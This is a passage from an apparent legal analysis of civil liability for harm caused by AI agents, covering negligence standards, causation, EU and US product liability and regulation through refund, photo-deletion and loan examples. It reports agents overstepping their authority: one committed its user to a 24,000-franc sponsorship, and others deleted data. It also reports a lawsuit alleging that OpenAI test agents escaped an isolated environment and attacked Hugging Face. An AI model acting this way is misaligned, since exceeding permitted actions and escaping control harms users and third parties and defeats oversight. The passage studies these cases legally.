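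*Operational Agency* (2026) raises an objection to fault-based claims of this kind. The user of an autonomous system can say that their instructions were general and lawful, and the developer can say that it made a general-purpose tool. If both are right, the system's autonomy makes it hard to say what harm anyone should have foreseen, or even what standard of care to apply. That may be true when an agent does something bizarre. In the boots case, it is fairly easy to say what a careful company would have done, since trying on boots at home is common and defining "unused" takes only a sentence. It is harder to say how much a company must spend on more expensive precautions.

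### What a precaution is worth

The best-known answer comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing*, a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour while its attendant was away. The judge, Learned Hand, treated carelessness as a comparison of costs. A person should take a precaution if

*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* is the probability of harm without it and *L* is the size of the loss. Most precautions reduce a risk without removing it, so the useful comparison is between the cost of the precaution and the expected harm that it prevents.

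Suppose the shop's agent wrongly refuses 1,000 refunds a year, worth 80 euros each on average. The expected harm is 80,000 euros. For 15,000 euros a year, the shop could have a clerk review the refusals and catch 70% of the wrong ones. The review would prevent

0.70 × 1,000 × 80 = 56,000 euros

of harm. That is much more than 15,000 euros, so on Hand's test a shop that skips the review is negligent. The review stops being worthwhile when the agent makes fewer than about 268 wrong refusals a year, because it then prevents less than 15,000 euros of harm.

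Even with the review, 300 customers a year would wrongly lose a total of 24,000 euros. Suppose a second review would cost another 15,000 euros and catch half of those cases. The second review would prevent only 12,000 euros of harm, so the shop would not have to add it. The 300 customers could not win a negligence claim, although the shop had wrongly refused them.

Critics of negligence worry about this remainder. The Law Gazette reports that consultation on the Legal Statement raised questions about "liability gaps", including cases where harm results even though deploying the AI was reasonable. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, similarly doubts whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk to third parties. But negligence has never covered every accident. A careful driver, for example, can injure a pedestrian without being liable.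 Those who want the remainder covered are arguing for strict liability.

The calculation also depends heavily on the 70% catch rate. A clerk can easily spot a wrong payout amount but may agree with a defensible mistake. If the clerk caught only 15% of the wrong refusals, the same review would prevent 12,000 euros of harm, and the shop would not be negligent for skipping it. Defining the unclear words might be a better precaution. If 200 of the wrong refusals happened because "unused" was unclear, adding one sentence to define it could prevent up to 16,000 euros of harm and would cost perhaps a few hundred euros to draft and test.

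Hand's formula also shows why a shop might not take these precautions voluntarily. The shop keeps the money whenever the agent wrongly refuses a refund, so the review would cost it 15,000 euros in wages and another 56,000 euros in refunds, not counting any goodwill the shop gained. The threat of liability is supposed to correct this, but few customers will sue over 80 euros.

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* objects that the formula comes too close to letting the ends justify the means, and notes that scholars disagree about using it to define negligence. That objection is stronger when the harm is a death than when it is a lost refund. In practice, courts seldom have such precise figures. The formula is most useful for identifying what the parties should argue about, which here is how many refusals were wrong and how many of those a reviewer would have noticed.

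### Can a system that works as designed be negligent?

A company can be careless in deciding what to build, a point Mangham overlooks in claiming that nobody can hold a system negligent for doing what it was designed to do. If a manufacturer fits a heavy van with the brakes of a small car, the manufacturer is to blame when the van fails to stop, even if the brakes work exactly as designed. A returns agent that never asks about unclear words could likewise be negligently designed. But while any engineer can test whether brakes are too weak, someone has to decide how many wrong judgements are too many for an agent.

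*Reasonable AI* (Diamantis, 2025) proposes calling an AI system negligent if its injury rate is higher than the combined rate for people and AI systems doing the same kind of work. Diamantis argues that comparing AI only with people would set the bar too low, because AI can and should outperform people at many tasks, and that comparing it only with other AI systems is often impossible, because there are too few of them.

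If people have an error rate of *h*, AI systems have an average error rate of *a*, and AI does a share *s* of the work, the combined rate is

(1 − *s*)*h* + *sa*

Suppose clerks wrongly refuse 4% of refund requests and AI agents wrongly refuse 2% on average. One shop's agent wrongly refuses 2.5%, and it handles too few requests to affect the average.

| Share of requests that AI handles | Combined error rate | The shop's agent, at 2.5% |
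|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.8% | Not negligent |
| 50% | 3.0% | Not negligent |
| 90% | 2.2% | Negligent |

The shop's agent has not changed, but the standard has become stricter because safer systems now do more of the work. If the average AI error rate also fell to 1%, the combined rate in the last row would drop to 1.3%. A company that bought a good agent and never updated it could become negligent as the standard tightens.

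The test answers Mangham because it doesn't depend on whether the system worked as designed, or whether each decision was defensible on its own. Suppose half of all clerks would refuse a refund for boots tried on indoors, but the agent refuses every time. A competent clerk could have made any one of its refusals, but together they harm twice as many customers as clerks would have. Diamantis would treat that difference in frequency as fault.

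His proposal is not current law, and it would be hard to apply to refunds. Traffic accidents are fairly easy to count, but a wrong refusal usually comes to light only if a customer challenges it. The result also depends on how a court defines the "same type of conduct". An agent that handles ordinary returns well but always misreads "unused" might pass if the court counted all returns, but fail if it counted only those involving that word. And if most shops used agents that misread the word in the same way, the shared mistake would raise the combined rate, so none of them would stand out.

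A shop could also pass the test while making its own customers worse off. If its clerks had wrongly refused only 1% of requests, replacing them with an agent that wrongly refuses 2.5% would more than double the errors, yet the agent's error rate would still be below the combined rate in the first two rows.

### Checking the design instead of the decision

In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) would have courts examine how an agent was built instead of its error rate. An agent would meet his "Reasonable Agent" standard if its design included four safeguards.

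| Safeguard | What it requires | In the boots case |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint verification | The agent describes a high-risk action and gets approval before taking it | A clerk approves the refusal before the agent closes the case |
| Epistemic transparency | The agent shows its sources and how uncertain it is | The agent warns staff that the policy does not define "unused" |
| Runtime grounding | The agent regularly checks that it is still pursuing the user's goal | This adds little, because the agent takes only a few steps |
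| Forensic logging | The company in control of the records keeps them in a form that reveals tampering | The log shows the customer's message, the policy and each tool call |

One of Yao's examples comes from a March 2026 New York Times report. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and committed Heyneman to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (roughly $31,000). Heyneman said he could not pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

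Yao compares Heyneman to someone who hires an independent contractor, because Heyneman chose the goal and left the method to the agent. If the agent had no spending cap and did not have to ask before making a large commitment, the developer or deployer might be liable. If Heyneman had knowingly let the agent make contracts as it saw fit, he would share the fault. By the same reasoning, any claim the shop made against the software firm would be weaker because the shop told its agent to use its own judgement on returns.

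The standard is easier to apply to Davos than to the boots. Yao counts an action as high-risk if it is irreversible, affects third parties, involves significant money or has legal consequences. A $31,000 sponsorship qualifies. Refusing a 180-euro refund affects a third party and her legal rights, so it might qualify too. But if a clerk had to approve every refusal, the shop would lose much of the saving it bought the agent for. A court would still have to decide which refusals were important enough to check, and it would probably weigh costs much as Hand did.

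Judges can check whether a feature exists more easily than they can evaluate an AI's output, as Yao argues, but a feature can exist and do very little. If the agent asks for approval hundreds of times a day, the returns manager may stop reading the requests. Yao acknowledges that people may get used to confirming requests, and that nobody has yet tested the standard against court decisions.

### Extending negligence to the worst behaviour

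In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Yale law professor Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main basis for claims over foundation models, the general-purpose models on which agents run. Most earlier legal scholarship on AI favored other kinds of liability. He thinks the flexibility of negligence suits a technology that can work as a speaker, a tool or an agent in almost any field. He also argues that negligence takes better account of benefits the developer isn't paid for. A developer that had to pay for all the harm its model caused, but earned only part of the value it created, might withhold a model that did more good than harm.

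He would still change negligence law in two ways. Courts would extend the duty of care to financial and emotional harm when a model behaves in a way closely analogous to serious human wrongdoing. They would also adopt a "malfunction doctrine", borrowed from product liability. Under this doctrine, a claimant could take the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness if the model did something closely analogous to a crime or an intentional wrong, or clearly violated legitimate expectations of safe performance. A model could "malfunction" in this sense without having a technical fault.

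These changes would remove the two biggest obstacles for someone whose bank account an AI agent had emptied, but they would do little for the boots customer. Refusing a refund on a reasonable reading of a policy is nothing like theft, and it does not clearly violate anyone's expectations of safety. The distinction seems sensible, because a jury can infer that something went wrong in development when an agent steals, but can infer very little from a decision that many careful people would also have made.

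Ramakrishnan defends negligence but thinks regulation is urgently needed as well, because developers who fear being sued have a reason not to investigate or disclose the risks of their models. What they find could become evidence against them. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, is more confident in general legal rules and warns that new laws written for a particular technology tend to favour established companies and soon become outdated. The existing rules work well for the boots customer, who has a contract. Dickinson's argument is weaker where the only evidence of carelessness is inside the company, since a court can't apply a general rule to facts that nobody recorded.

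### Proving carelessness in an English court

One way English courts deal with missing evidence is "claimant benevolence". When a defendant's own breach of duty has made something hard to prove, a court can view the claimant's evidence generously and the defendant's critically. In *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet Company* (2010), for example, an employer had failed to measure the noise on its ships, which made it hard to prove that noise had damaged a crew member's hearing. According to Mandagere, the Taskforce thinks claimant benevolence could help people harmed by AI. It could apply, for example, if an application developer should have made sure that certain inputs were recorded but did not.

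Even a complete log might not show why the agent refused the refund, because the reason an agent gives may not be what produced its decision. The Taskforce suggests filling this gap with experiments. A&O Shearman mentions simulations that compare different inputs or safeguards, and these could work well in the boots case. An expert could give the agent the customer's message 100 times with the original policy and 100 times with a definition of "unused" added. If it refused 70 times under the original policy but only 5 times with the definition, a court could fairly conclude that a definition would probably have got her the refund. The test would work only if someone had kept the same version of the model and its instructions.

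The usual "but for" test can also fail when several companies were careless. Mandagere explains that a claimant may then succeed against a company whose negligence materially contributed to the damage, even if that negligence alone would not have caused it. Suppose a firm negligently let its maintenance agent delete files without approval, and the hosting company negligently gave the agent access to other customers' data. Another customer who lost data might succeed against either company. But the rule applies only where there are several wrongdoers and the harm would not have happened without their combined actions, so it does not help a claimant if everyone took reasonable care.

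In rare cases, it is scientifically impossible to prove what caused the harm. The House of Lords faced this problem in *Fairchild* (2002), where several employers had exposed workers to asbestos and nobody could tell whose asbestos had caused their cancer. The court held that the workers only had to show that each employer's breach had materially increased the risk. The Taskforce suggests that courts might take a similar approach to AI because it is opaque. But courts have so far applied *Fairchild* only to personal injury, so it is unlikely to help anyone who has lost only money.

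Defendants may argue that the agent's own decision broke the chain of causation between their carelessness and the harm. The Taskforce compares an autonomous AI to a child. An adult who carelessly leaves a child with something dangerous usually remains responsible for what the child does with it, even if the child acts deliberately. Whittaker reports that developers and deployers are likely to be liable for harm that an AI causes autonomously, unless the harm was unforeseeable. The comparison makes sense for causation, because people use agents to make decisions, but it does not establish that anyone was careless.

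A claimant who proves all this may still receive less because of contributory negligence. In England this reduces damages in proportion to the claimant's fault, whereas the American rule in Nguyen and colleagues' study left a partly responsible victim with nothing. If a court found the neighbour 20% responsible for the loss because they ignored two warnings about backups, they would recover $80,000 of the $100,000. The Taskforce expects such reductions mainly in commercial disputes, for instance when a business ignores the instructions for its AI system or fails to step in when errors first appear. A shop that kept using its agent after 200 complaints could face this defence if it sued the software firm. The boots customer seems not to have been at fault, since she gave an honest account of trying on her boots.

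### When not using AI is careless

The Taskforce also thinks professionals can be negligent for not using AI. Its examples include a radiologist who does not use a system that could have detected a cancer, and a solicitor who does not suggest that a client with many documents to review consider an AI tool. Mandagere calls this striking. A&O Shearman points out that choosing between suitable tools is normally a matter for the professional's judgement, and thinks liability is likely only when the choice could have made a major difference.

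In a 1932 American case, *The T.J. Hooper*, two tugs lost their barges in a storm. The tugs had no working radios, so their crews had missed the weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held that a whole industry could be too slow to adopt a useful device.

A business may be careless if it uses an agent without checking it. As agents improve, it may also become careless to rely on people who make more mistakes. Shops are a long way from this point with refunds, and nobody has good figures on how often either clerks or agents get them wrong. For professionals, the more immediate risk is poor supervision. The Taskforce considers that using AI without overseeing its output is likely to be negligent, and telling clients about the AI does not excuse a failure to take reasonable care.

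### Autonomy and foreseeability in California

Under section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue in defence that the system "autonomously caused the harm". The rule covers every party in the boots case, from the model developer to the shop, but it does not make any of them liable. The claimant still has to prove the rest of the case, and defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's share of the fault.

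The software firm in the server case could not avoid responsibility by arguing that the AI chose to delete the data, but it could argue that nobody could have foreseen the deletion. Both defences rely on the agent's freedom to choose its own method, but evidence about the company's conduct can answer only the second. The claimant could respond with test results, earlier incidents or warnings from other companies.

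Much then depends on how precisely a defendant has to foresee the harm. Hardly anyone could have predicted that an agent would delete this neighbour's week-old orders, but it is easy to predict that an agent with permission to delete files will sometimes delete the wrong ones. Yao discusses a proposal to count a failure as foreseeable if it is of a known type, even if the particular failure was not foreseeable. He accepts that this can establish a duty of care, but argues that it does not settle how to divide the fault between the user and the developer. Judging by type seems right for deciding whether a company should have taken precautions, because backups, approval steps and the like protect against whole classes of error.

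A lawsuit that California filed against OpenAI on 16 November 2026 also depends heavily on what the company should have foreseen. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a supposedly isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Rob Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" on the grounds that OpenAI had tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped, and that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it.

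Bonta's suit accuses OpenAI of unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance, not of negligence. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, explains the nuisance claim as putting critical infrastructure, institutions and the public at risk. Bonta wants a judge to order changes and to make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices. The court has not yet ruled on the allegations, and its decision would not directly settle what a negligence claimant has to prove. An attack on another company is also nothing like a defensible mistake. But Bonta's foreseeability argument would work much the same way in a negligence case, because it is based on what OpenAI knew and how it ran its tests, not on the agents' individual decisions.

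Earlier incidents are central to that argument. According to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), the state alleges that OpenAI officials admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and that the company has refused to provide detailed information about these incidents. Such a record would make it difficult to call the next escape a surprise. It also illustrates Ramakrishnan's concern, since a company that investigates its failures thoroughly creates evidence that a claimant can use.

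OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. That might help it show that its precautions were normal for the industry, but it is a poor argument that the danger was unforeseeable, since OpenAI could have expected a problem that every lab has identified. The tribunal's decision would similarly put the shop in the boots case on notice. Before the decision, the shop could say that it had no reason to doubt the strict reading of "unused". If its agent kept refusing refunds for boots tried on indoors after the decision, the shop could no longer call the harm unforeseeable or the mistake defensible.

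## Product liability and the question of defect

Someone harmed by an AI agent may also be able to claim under product liability, which is a form of strict liability. She has to show that the product was defective and that the defect harmed her, but not that anyone was careless, so a manufacturer that tested its agent thoroughly can still have to pay. This could help her after a defensible mistake, when everyone may have taken reasonable care, though she would have to show that an agent which made a reasonable choice was defective. Product liability also doesn't cover many of the losses that business agents cause.

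### Software as a product

The European Union's new product liability rules, set out in the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), cover products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, while a 1985 directive still applies to older ones. The 1985 rules left unclear what counted as a product. The new rules include software, whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud, and treat the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. They exempt free and open-source software that is not supplied commercially, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for its defects.

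Many agents are sold by subscription and change every few months, so it can be hard to tell when the new rules start to apply to them. If an update substantially changes a product, the Directive treats the result as a new product from that day. An agent first sold in 2025 could therefore come under the new rules when its maker installs a much more powerful model in 2027.

Each member state also has to write the rules into its own law. Germany has done so, and consumers there will be able to claim for lost data (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). Austria is late. Five days before the deadline, its government had not yet put a bill to parliament (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). A directive normally binds governments, not companies, so Austrian consumers may have to rely on the old rules for a while.

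### Which losses count

Only people, not companies, can claim under the Directive, and only for death or injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used solely for work, and the destruction or corruption of data. Purely financial loss, discrimination and breaches of privacy do not trigger liability by themselves. The table applies these limits to cases from earlier sections, as if European law governed all of them.

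| Loss | Could the victim claim? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The boots customer's 180-euro refund | No | The loss is purely financial |
| The order data of the restaurant's neighbour | No | The neighbour used the data for business |
| The money Heyneman paid to attend Davos | No | The loss is purely financial |
| A job applicant's rejection by biased software | No | Discrimination alone does not count |
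| The injury to a warehouse worker hit by a forklift | Yes, if the routing agent was defective | Personal injury counts |

The worker could also claim lost wages, because financial losses count when they follow from an injury. The boots customer has only a financial loss, so her claim fails whether or not the agent was defective. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), the rule makes companies that sell agents under their own brand liable for harm to people but not for lost money. This is roughly right, although the rule also covers damage to belongings and private files.

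The Directive's limits exclude most of what business agents do, since these agents mainly make decisions about payments, prices, contracts and applications. Victims can still sue under contract law or in negligence, because the Directive does not affect those claims.

### "Clean up my laptop"

An agent that works in someone's home is more likely to cause a loss that product liability law covers. Suppose a consumer buys a home agent in 2027 and tells it to "clean up" her nearly full laptop. The agent finds a folder of 6,000 photographs from an old phone. It compares 50 of them with her online album, finds all 50 there, decides that the folder is a duplicate and permanently deletes it. But 40 of the photographs had never reached the album. A data-recovery firm charges her 300 euros to get them back.

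"Clean up" can mean sorting files or deleting the ones nobody needs, and the second reading makes sense for a full laptop. The check was also sensible but unlucky. A random sample of 50 would include none of the 40 missing photographs about 72% of the time. A friend helping her might well have done the same, so the deletion was arguably a defensible mistake.

The 300 euros can count as compensation for destroyed data. Januschewsky notes that the old 500-euro deductible for property damage is disappearing, which makes small claims like this one possible. If the album had contained every photograph, she could have downloaded them again for free and would have had no claim. She would also have no claim for photographs she used partly for work. The rule for physical property is more generous, so if an agent ruined a camera she used for both work and family holidays, she could claim for it.

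She can sue several companies. The company that built the agent counts as its manufacturer, and so does a retailer that sells it under its own brand. The model developer is liable too if its model was a defective component that made the agent defective. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, she can sue the importer. A shop that merely resold the agent is liable only if it fails to tell her within a month who supplied it or which company in the EU is responsible. If several companies are liable, the Directive lets her collect the full amount from any of them, and none can avoid this liability through its terms and conditions.

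### Is one misjudgement a defect?

Under the Directive, a product is defective if it is less safe than the law requires or than the public at large may reasonably expect, regardless of what this customer hoped for. Because the test concerns safety rather than quality, an agent that sorted her photographs into useless folders would be a bad product but not a defective one. Since deleted data counts as damage, safety presumably includes not destroying people's files.

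The manufacturer would argue that nobody can expect an agent to guess correctly every time it gets a vague instruction, and that a sensible person could have made this mistake. The first point is fair. The second matters less than it would in a negligence claim, because people may expect different things from software than from a friend. A mistake that would be defensible for a person can therefore reveal a defect in a product. A friend checks 50 photographs because comparing 6,000 would take all day, but software can compare all of them quickly, and most people would probably expect it to do so before permanently deleting anything.

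One of the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Directive, states that a manufacturer that designs a product able to "develop unexpected behaviour" should remain liable for the harm this causes. The rule itself still requires a defect, and a recital cannot replace the rule it explains, even though this one, read alone, would make the manufacturer liable for almost any unexpected harm.

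The question is harder if the agent was better designed. Suppose it compared every photograph, moved the folder to a bin for 30 days and told her, but she overlooked the message. The album held smaller, compressed copies, and she had wanted to keep the originals in the folder. Whether a compressed copy is a duplicate depends on what the owner wants it for. The agent chose a reasonable answer and gave her an easy way to correct it. One mistake of this kind is probably not a defect, because people can't reasonably expect much more from an agent.

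She might still succeed by showing that the agent makes such mistakes too often. In *Boston Scientific*, a 2015 case about pacemakers, the EU's Court of Justice held that a court can treat every device in a series as defective if the series has a potential defect, without proof that the particular device has the fault. The Directive takes a similar approach to products from the same series as one already proven defective. This approach suits software well because thousands of customers may run the same version.

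An excessive error rate raises a problem of causation, however, because even an acceptable agent would make some of the same mistakes. Let *r* be the agent's actual rate of wrong deletions and *a* the highest rate that people have to accept. The chance that an acceptable agent would have avoided a particular deletion is roughly

(*r* − *a*) / *r*

If the acceptable rate is one wrong deletion in 10,000 jobs and this agent makes three, the chance that the defect caused a given wrong deletion is two in three. If the agent makes 1.5, the chance is one in three. Under a "more likely than not" standard, the customer could prove causation only if the agent's error rate was more than double the acceptable rate. Many European courts require stronger proof.

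Neither the Directive nor anyone else has set an acceptable error rate for agents. An older product is not defective just because a better one exists, so the customer could not win merely by pointing to a rival agent that makes fewer mistakes. But courts judge a product by the standards of the time when it left the manufacturer's control, and a company that can still update its agent still controls it. The company therefore could not defend an agent's behaviour in 2030 by arguing that people expected less in 2027.

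### Evidence and defences

The customer has to prove the defect, her loss and the causal link between them. If she presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the Directive lets her ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose evidence it has, such as the agent's log, test results and similar complaints. The court has to limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets. It can also require the manufacturer to present complicated records in an understandable form.

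Courts must also presume some things in her favour unless the manufacturer disproves them.

| Situation | What the court presumes | Effect in the photograph case |
|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence | A defect | Useful if the company withholds the agent's log |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this harm | A defect | Useful only if such a rule applies to home agents |
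| An obvious malfunction caused the harm | A defect | Little use, because deleting files is one way to clean up |
| The product is defective and the harm is typical of that defect | Causation | Useful once she has established a defect |
| Proof is excessively difficult, but a defect or causal link is likely | A defect, causation or both | Useful for technical questions about the model |

The standard example of an obvious malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes in normal use, and a defensible mistake is almost the opposite of that. The last presumption is more generous, and she could use it without explaining how the AI works. But in her case the log might show exactly what happened. The dispute would then be about what the public is entitled to expect, which a presumption about facts can't settle.

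Manufacturers also have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available, regardless of what the company itself knew. This would be hard to argue for an agent that deletes files on a guess, since Shayegani and colleagues had already found desktop agents doing this in 2025. Manufacturers normally also avoid liability if the defect probably arose after the sale, but the Directive removes this defence for defects caused by software or updates they control.

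The model developer has a separate defence if the defect was in the agent's design rather than its model. It could argue, for example, that the builder should have added a confirmation step. The customer's own fault can also reduce her compensation. Her instruction was vague, but manufacturers have to allow for foreseeable carelessness, and people often give assistants instructions like hers.

### Software and design defects in the United States

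American product liability is mostly state law, and courts often follow the *Restatement*, an influential summary by the American Law Institute. *Operational Agency* notes that the *Restatement* ties liability to "tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption". Software fits this definition badly. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a federal appeals court rejected a product claim over an algorithm that helped judges decide whom to release before trial. The court reasoned that the algorithm was neither tangible nor sold commercially, and that information and recommendations are not products.

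More recent decisions have been less strict. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the mother of a teenager who died by suicide sued the company behind a chatbot app he had used. A federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. Under that approach, how a home agent handles deletion looks more like a product feature than speech.

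The claimant then has to prove a defect. If a product leaves the factory different from its intended design, the manufacturer is liable however careful it was. If the claimant argues that the design itself is defective, many states require them to show that a reasonable alternative would have been safer. In the photograph case, good candidates include comparing every file or keeping deleted files for 30 days. But a court has to weigh the costs of these alternatives against the harm they would prevent, so liability for design, although called strict, works mostly like negligence.

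The distinction between manufacturing and design defects is hard to apply to AI because nobody writes out the model's behaviour in advance. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, argues that inadequate training data should count as a manufacturing defect. Victims could then win without proposing a better design. This would help when, for example, bad data makes an agent misread a medical scan. It would help less with an ambiguous instruction such as "clean up", since an agent trained on excellent data would still have to guess what the owner meant.

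The boots customer would do no better in the United States, where product liability generally excludes purely financial losses. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, the law professor Ryan Calo predicts that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful. Most claimants would then have to prove negligence.

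### The directive that the EU abandoned

The European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2022) was supposed to cover much of what the product rules leave out. It would have applied to fault-based claims by any type of victim for any type of damage, including claims by businesses and by people who had lost only money.

The draft articles reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)496* would have helped claimants in two ways. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems, and would have presumed a breach of duty if a company refused. Courts would also have presumed that a defendant's fault had led to the AI's output if the claimant proved the fault, showed that it had probably influenced the output, and proved that the output had caused the damage. For AI that was not high-risk, this presumption would have applied only if the link between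 the fault and the output was excessively difficult to prove.

The second presumption could have helped the boots customer if the shop went bankrupt and she sued the software firm. The firm might have had to prove that its carelessness made no difference, instead of her having to prove that a clerk would have paid her. But she would still have needed to prove that the firm owed her a duty of care and breached it, because the proposal left national rules on fault unchanged. The proposal would not have helped the victim of a defensible mistake if everyone involved had been careful.

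The European Parliament's *AI liability directive* recalls that in 2020 members had asked for strict liability for operators of high-risk AI. The Commission chose a milder option because it feared that greater liability would hold back innovation. It planned to reconsider strict liability later, possibly with compulsory insurance.

That stage never came. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would drop the proposal, citing "no foreseeable agreement" (IAPP, *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration*). The formal notice followed on 6 October (EAPIL, *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability*, 2025). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, argued that the directive would have led to different rules in different countries (IPWatchdog, *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability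 Directive are Officially Scrapped*, 2025). In 2022 the Commission had defended it as a way to prevent such differences. Both arguments have some merit, because the proposal would have set a common minimum but let countries go further in favour of claimants.

The debate resumed after AI agents broke into outside companies' systems during tests in 2026. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI governance, says some members of the European Parliament see gaps in the protection of people and businesses when AI companies run dangerous experiments. The product rules do have such a gap, because they do not cover an agent that nobody has yet placed on the market or put into service, and a company like Hugging Face could not claim under them even if they did.

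Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members called for a new liability law in October. The Green member Kim van Sparrentak compared AI to a phone charger that explodes in someone's house, which nobody would call innovative. The centre-right member Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, already provides a full set of rules. Her reply is incomplete, since a fine under the AI Act does not compensate a victim. But the charger is a poor comparison for a defensible mistake, because an exploding charger is plainly defective and so already covered by existing product rules.

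### Should companies pay without a defect?

A broader form of strict liability would make a company pay for the harm its agent causes even if the agent was not defective and nobody was careless. The main argument for it is economic. Suppose a home agent wrongly deletes files worth 100,000 euros a year. Its maker can spend 20,000 euros to have it compare every file, which prevents 80,000 euros of the harm. Human review would cost another 30,000 euros and prevent only 10,000 euros more of the harm.

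Under both negligence and strict liability, a sensible maker pays for the comparison and skips the human review. Customers bear the remaining 20,000 euros of harm under negligence, while the maker bears it under strict liability. If the maker earns 30,000 euros a year from the agent before these costs, it makes a profit of 10,000 euros under negligence and keeps selling. Under strict liability, it loses 10,000 euros and has to improve the agent, raise the price or stop selling it. Strict liability therefore gives companies a reason to consider whether an agent is worth selling at all, as well as whether they have taken reasonable precautions.

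It would also spare victims from having to prove what went wrong inside a system they can't inspect. The Directive justifies liability without fault as the only adequate way to share the risks of modern technology fairly, but imposes it only for defective products.

The calculation works less well when an agent benefits people who do not pay for it. Developers may then withhold useful models, as Ramakrishnan worries. If the agent in the example also saved other people 50,000 euros a year, stopping sales would do more harm than good. This objection is weaker for a home agent, whose customers can pay a higher price, than for a general-purpose model whose benefits are spread across the economy. Herbosch sees benefits that developers are not paid for, along with complexity and opacity, as reasons to adjust the existing rules rather than replace them.

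Strict liability could also discourage companies from replacing people with safer software. Suppose clerks make harmful but reasonable mistakes in 4% of cases and an agent does so in 2%. If the company has to pay for the agent's mistakes but not for the clerks', it may keep the clerks even though they harm twice as many people. Extending strict liability to the clerks' mistakes would solve this, but it would change the law for every business with employees.

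The Parliament's 2020 proposal would have made operators pay for harm, but Anat Lior, a law professor quoted by Axios, thinks the leading AI developers are often best placed to bear primary responsibility. Neither answer suits every case, because the maker of the home agent decides whether it can delete files permanently, while the shop in the boots case decides what its returns policy means. Dickinson, who prefers general rules, also warns that laws written for one technology can lock in early designs. That is a good reason to avoid detailed rules about today's agents, but a short rule about who pays for deleted files need not specify a design.

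The biggest difficulty with strict liability is deciding what counts as harm. Almost every business decision leaves someone worse off. A refused refund, a rejected loan and a lost contract all cost somebody money, yet most of these decisions are correct. Without a test of fault or defect, a court would need another way to identify the wrong decisions. Strict liability is most workable when an agent injures someone or destroys files the owner wanted to keep, because the wrong is easy to identify. For the boots, a tribunal would first have to interpret the returns policy, and strict liability would then add nothing to the customer's contract claim.

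## What regulators require of companies that let AI decide

Regulators can investigate and fine a company even if nobody has sued it. Most of their rules on automated decisions concern procedures, such as telling people about the AI, keeping records and offering a human review. A company can usually make a defensible mistake without breaking these rules if it followed the procedures, but skipping them can break the rules even if all its decisions are right.

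How much a company has to do depends on what its agent decides. In one hypothetical case, a bank lends only to people with a "regular income", and its agent turns down a freelance translator who earns money every month but never the same amount. In another, an employer asks for "recent experience", and its agent rejects a bookkeeper who stopped working for two years because of illness. Neither company defined its phrase, and a competent person could have read it either way. The table shows which rules cover these decisions and the refund for the boots.

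| Rules | Boots refund | Loan | Job application |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for high-risk systems | No | Yes, from December 2027 | Yes, from December 2027 |
| EU data protection law, Article 22 | Probably not | Yes, if no person really decides | Yes, if no person really decides |
| Colorado's law on automated decisions | No | Yes, from January 2027 | Yes, from January 2027 |
| US Federal Trade Commission Act | Yes | Yes, but not for banks | Rarely |
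| Singapore's framework for AI agents | Yes, but voluntary | Yes, but voluntary | Yes, but voluntary |
| UK rules for senior managers in finance | No | Yes | Rarely |

### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The AI Act imposes its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include AI in certain regulated products and AI for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, gives employment screening and credit scoring as examples from the list, which does not include refunds.

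William Fry's *High-Risk AI in Financial Services* explains that a system for a listed use can avoid the high-risk label if it only performs a narrow procedural task. An agent that files job applications by date might qualify. The agents that rejected the translator and the bookkeeper would not qualify, because the exemption excludes systems that profile people, for instance by evaluating their finances or work history.

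The Act divides the duties between the deployer and the "provider". Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the definitions, under which a provider develops a system, or has someone develop it, and supplies it under its own name. The software firm that built the loan agent would normally be the provider and the bank would be the deployer, but a bank that built its own agent would be both.

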